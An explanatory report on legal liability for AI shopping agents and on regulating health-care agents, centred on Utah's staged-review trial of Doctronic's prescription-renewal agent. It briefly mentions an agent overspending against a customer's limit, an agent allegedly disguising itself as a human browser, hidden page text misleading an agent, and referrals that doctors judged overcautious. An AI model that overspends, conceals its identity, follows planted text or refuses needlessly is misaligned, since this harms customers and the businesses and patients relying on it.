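The law is clearest when the agent didn't cause the problem. If a retailer sends a broken blender, it owes the customer a remedy even if an agent placed the order. If a thief uses a stolen credit card through an agent, US federal law limits the cardholder's liability to $50. The card network's rules divide the rest between the card issuer and the merchant. For online purchases, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the issuer verified the customer's identity.

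The difficult case is an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by spending $180 on a blender when the customer set a limit of $60. She can argue that she never authorised the purchase, but US credit-card law doesn't treat a purchase as unauthorised if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning that the customer's conduct made it reasonable to believe the buyer could act for her. Giving an agent access to the card may be enough. Under debit-card rules, purchases by somebody to whom the customer gave the means of payment similarly count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop the transfers. Both rules refer to a "person", and how they apply to software is unsettled.

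Contract law is less favourable to the customer. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed its actions. The retailer can therefore argue that the sale is binding. The customer might try to recover her money from the company that supplied the agent, but the company's terms of service may limit what she can claim.

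*Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the question of liability "wide open", and *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes customers' legal protections as murky. ChatGPT Wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", so customers still have to show that their disputes qualify.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
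|---|---|---|
| The retailer sent a broken blender | Retailer | Little |
| A thief used the card through an agent | Bank or retailer | Little |
| The agent made a poor choice within its limits | Customer, unless she can return the item | Whether the agent's supplier owes her anything |
| The agent spent $180 against a $60 limit | Unclear | Whether the purchase was authorised |
| A page's hidden text misled the agent | Probably the seller, if it planted the text | Who pays if a stranger planted it |

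Consumers in the EU can avoid many of these disputes because they can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. It doesn't matter whether the customer or her agent chose the wrong blender, though she may have to pay for return postage. The right has exceptions, including the concert tickets in AP2's example, because they are for a fixed date. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return something they don't want, so a customer there depends largely on the shop's policy.

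Signed permissions should make some disputes easier to settle. If the permission allows up to $60 and the charge is $180, the records show that somebody skipped a required check. If the charge is $54, the retailer can show that the purchase was within the customer's limits. But the AP2 specification doesn't cover dispute procedures or how long companies must keep the records. Card networks will have to decide how much weight to give a signed permission. The retailer should keep the permission and both receipts for as long as it keeps the refund agent's logs.

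These disputes will also reach the retailer's refund agent. A claim such as "My assistant bought the wrong blender" falls outside that agent's operating envelope, which covers only damaged, late or missing items. The agent should pass the claim to an employee, who can compare the order with the signed permission, if there is one.

### When the agent doesn't identify itself

Often there won't be a record of permission for the retailer to check. Some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where she is already signed in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that the retailer then receives the same account details and device signals as it would if she were clicking herself. Software that looks for automated behaviour may sometimes detect the agent, but it can't show what the customer allowed.

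Companies already disagree about whether shopping agents must identify themselves. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in its Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome user. A duty to identify agents would help with established companies like Perplexity but would do little about agents run by fraudsters.

Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends preparing for both kinds of visitor. In his "Know Your Agent" checks, the shop establishes who runs the agent, whether the customer's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action is within the shop's own limits. If all three checks pass, the shop acts and sends the customer a receipt. An agent that provides no evidence can't pass the first two, but the shop can still enforce its own limits because they apply whether a person or an agent placed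 the order.

The retailer could set limits like these:

- A customer can buy at most three of the same appliance without further confirmation.
- An order to a new address needs fresh confirmation if it costs more than $150.
- The retailer waits 30 minutes before packing an order, and the customer can cancel from her phone in the meantime.
- Warranties and subscriptions are never selected in advance.

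An agent in the browser can click "Yes, I'm sure" to confirm a purchase itself, and if it can read the customer's email, it can also enter a code sent there. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone is much harder for the agent to complete alone. The confirmation request should show the item, the price and the delivery address.

Asking every customer to confirm would cost too much. If 3% of customers abandon a $200 order when asked to confirm it, and the retailer makes $40 on each such order, asking costs the retailer an average of 0.03 × $40 = $1.20 per order. If a mistaken purchase costs the retailer $30 in postage and repackaging, and confirmation prevents every mistake, asking pays for itself only if more than $1.20 / $30 = 4% of those orders would have been mistakes. Few shops have an error rate that high on ordinary orders, but the rate could easily be higher for unusual ones, such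 as ten blenders sent to an address the customer has never used.

Blocking every suspected agent would be simpler, but the retailer would lose legitimate sales and sometimes turn away human customers. Limits on orders also protect against problems unrelated to AI, such as a stolen password or a child using a parent's phone. The retailer can introduce these limits now, before FIDO and EMVCo finish their standards, and keep them afterwards for agents that never adopt those standards.

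## Standards for agents in health care

Mistakes in health care can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a bleed caused by the wrong prescription. Health care also has two kinds of rule that ordinary retail doesn't. Regulators must authorise many medical products before anyone can sell them, and only licensed people may practise medicine. Both rules are much older than AI agents, and how far they apply to an agent depends mostly on what it is for.

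### Three agents in one clinic

Suppose a clinic runs three agents on the same model. One books visits and prepares bills, another suggests doses to doctors, and the third tells patients whether to keep taking their pills.

| Use | Main US authority | What someone must show before use |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | The federal health department, for privacy and Medicare bills | A privacy contract and a security risk assessment, but not that the agent works |
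| Support for clinicians | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the tool is exempt | Nothing to the FDA if exempt; otherwise, usually evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Advice or treatment | FDA for the product, state licensing boards for the practice of medicine | FDA authorisation if the agent is a regulated device, and a licensed professional or a state waiver |

Congress removed administrative software from the FDA's authority in 2016. A clinic is still responsible for a false bill to Medicare, whether a clerk or an AI agent prepared it. A private Medicare plan can't refuse care as medically unnecessary until a doctor or another qualified health professional has reviewed the refusal.

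A clinic's booking agent is no longer purely administrative if it decides whether a caller who mentions chest pain needs an ambulance or an appointment. The clinic can keep the agent's role administrative by having a nurse take over whenever a caller mentions a symptom.

The 2016 law also exempts some software that supports clinicians. The software must work from ordinary medical information, not from scans or signals such as heart traces. It must make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for them independently. An agent that suggests a dose and shows the guideline and the patient's kidney results could qualify, but placing the order itself would go beyond making a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these tools, saying it would not enforce device rules against some that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically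 appropriate.

That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. But the FDA regulates products by their intended use, so a company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims may stay outside the device rules, even if thousands of people ask it about their medications.

### A medical device whose model keeps changing

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, US law has allowed a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result would be good enough, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

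This works well for software that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. The manufacturer can plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as the retrained version still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set.

A predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device for the FDA to review, is a poor fit for an agent built on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA's guidance calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but the model may be replaced every few months, and the manufacturer can't describe in advance how the next one will differ. A plan could allow any new model that passes 2,000 test cases, but the agent may encounter situations that none of the cases cover.

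A new FDA review for every update to an agent isn't practical. The FDA's target for its most common type of device review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, so an agent updated quarterly would spend most of the year under review. The manufacturer's most realistic option is to freeze the model version, which works until the model's developer retires it.

### What hospitals check for themselves

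Hospitals often buy AI that the FDA has never reviewed. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance meant to help with this. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

The most useful advice for a hospital buying an agent is to validate it locally, which means checking that it works on the hospital's own patients. Suppose a vendor tested an agent that phones patients after surgery, and nearly all the test patients spoke English. A hospital in El Paso should find out whether the agent recognises signs of infection when patients describe them in Spanish. It could run the agent on old calls and compare its decisions with those the nurses recorded, then keep monitoring it after launch. The guidance calls for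 closer monitoring of riskier agents, so this one would need more than an agent that orders bandages.

The guidance is voluntary, sets no pass marks, and is meant for health AI in general. Hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it. Small hospitals may struggle to follow it because local validation takes data and staff that they often don't have.

### The United Kingdom draws the line elsewhere

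The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in the UK. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the notes. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on scribes treats products that summarise with generative AI as likely medical devices. It tells NHS organisations to buy scribes with at least Class I status. This is the lowest class, and manufacturers declare their own compliance with it. American vendors generally sell similar scribes without FDA review.

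England also has two mandatory safety standards for health software, which divide the work between manufacturer and deployer in a way that suits agents. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the product is acceptably safe. Under DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the product does the same for its own setting, so a clinic can't rely entirely on the vendor's paperwork. Each organisation also names a qualified clinician to oversee the work.

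### Two studies with real patients

Korom and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health built to check clinicians' notes during visits and warn of possible mistakes. They compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. Both companies helped to run the study. A clinician made every decision, so the results provide little evidence about an agent working alone.

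Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google agent that questions patients about their symptoms, with 100 adults before their appointments at a Boston medical centre. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the patients' own doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did. The study had no comparison group, and even with no safety stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%.

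### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has let an agent go further than either study did. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for up to 12 months and can extend the suspension twice. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose agent renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026.

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the title. The agent can renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal works like this:

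1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records.
3. It asks whether the drug still works and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

The agent must refer the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or the case falls outside medical guidelines. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

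The original agreement set three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later extended the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase two. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. This is an improvement, because doctors would learn very little about blood thinners from 250 renewals of allergy pills. But the blood-thinner class contains five drugs, so each could still have only about 50 reviews.

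### Missing records and risky drugs

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the trial was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal.

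Another complaint was that the agent could work without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether her kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records without making it a condition. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring records could shut out many of the people the trial is meant to help. The office also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records.

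The office's defence of the drug list is weaker. It wrote that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memo proposed laboratory tests for patients on four listed drugs: the diuretic chlorthalidone and the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. It also proposed that the agent ask about bleeding before each renewal of these blood thinners and refer patients who report any to a doctor. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

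### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Utah waived its own enforcement powers, but patients can still sue. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance for the AI or self-insure.

The doctor's responsibility is not entirely clear. The state's FAQ says that licensing standards for the doctors involved are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Such a doctor could apparently still be sued.

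Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. It now bars companies in these trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible as a doctor would be.

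Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If a prescribing agent is a medical device, it may need FDA review regardless of what Utah has agreed to. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That lets the trial continue but leaves the legal question open for later companies and states.

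### What the first five months showed

The state published early results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages but no number of cases, and notes that the sample was small. At those rates, 1,000 requests would have turned out like this:

| Agent's decision | Requests | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first doctor agreed with 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
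| Refer to a doctor | 280 | Doctors agreed with 193 and found 87 overcautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of the 720 cases, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

The 91% figure is better evidence than the 97%. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might object to a few of them.

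Both figures are also less reliable because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the agent had gathered. If the agent didn't ask about a new heart drug, the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing about the drug, just as the agent did. The American College of Physicians (2026) made the related objection that agreement rates alone don't show that the agent is safe to work independently. It also warned about automation bias and asked for independent evidence on whether the agent misses important problems.

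Some early signs are reassuring. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the agent's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, officials said that doctors agreed with the agent as often as with one another and that an outside evaluation had begun. The state didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

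Before the trial, a 2025 study of 500 urgent-care visits gave Doctronic reason to be confident in its agent. The agent's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. However, both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and diagnosing an urgent-care patient is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a long-term drug.

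### Should other industries copy staged review?

Utah is already extending the approach. In the autumn it approved Nolla Health's agent for first prescriptions of acne creams, with a doctor approving each one for the first 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the agent will then prescribe alone for 500 patients, with daily reviews afterwards. Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, the state's general rules for such trials require doctors to have agreed with the agent at least 95% of the time before they can stop approving prescriptions in advance, and return every decision to a doctor after a severe incident.

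There is a strong case for copying this approach, because a company learns how the agent handles real requests while a person can still prevent harm, and the agent works with less supervision only after good results. Doctors train similarly, and Utah's officials have suggested a "digital residency" for AI. The retailer could easily do something similar with its refund agent. Employees could approve the first 250 refunds and check the next 1,000 after the agent issues them, which would take just over three weeks at 400 refunds a week.

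Companies may still find it too slow. Doctronic was in phase one seven months after launch. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, each review costs $7.50, more than the renewal fee. This gives the company a strong incentive to finish phase one, which is a good reason for the state to decide when that happens.

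Frequent updates make the delay worse. If the retailer repeated both stages after every quarterly model change, its employees would spend about three weeks in every 13 checking all refunds. Doctronic's agreement doesn't require it to return to phase one when the model changes. That saves time, but the agent that later works alone may differ from the one doctors reviewed. Adjustments during phase one cause the same problem. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would make earlier reviews weaker evidence about the adjusted agent.

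The opposite criticism is that the stages are too short to find rare harms. If one renewal in 2,000 would seriously injure a patient, 250 reviews have only about a 12% chance of including such a case. Reviewing 1,250 raises the chance to 46%, if the doctor recognises the danger. Some harms appear months after the decision, so no review of the paperwork would catch them. To find those, the state would have to track patients' later hospital visits and compare them with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

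The small samples are the more serious problem, but staged review still finds common faults well, and that may be enough for the retailer's $45 refunds. Where a single mistake can kill, the list of permitted drugs matters more than the number of reviews. Removing flecainide from the list immediately protected patients from a bad flecainide renewal, without reviewers first having to find one in a sample.
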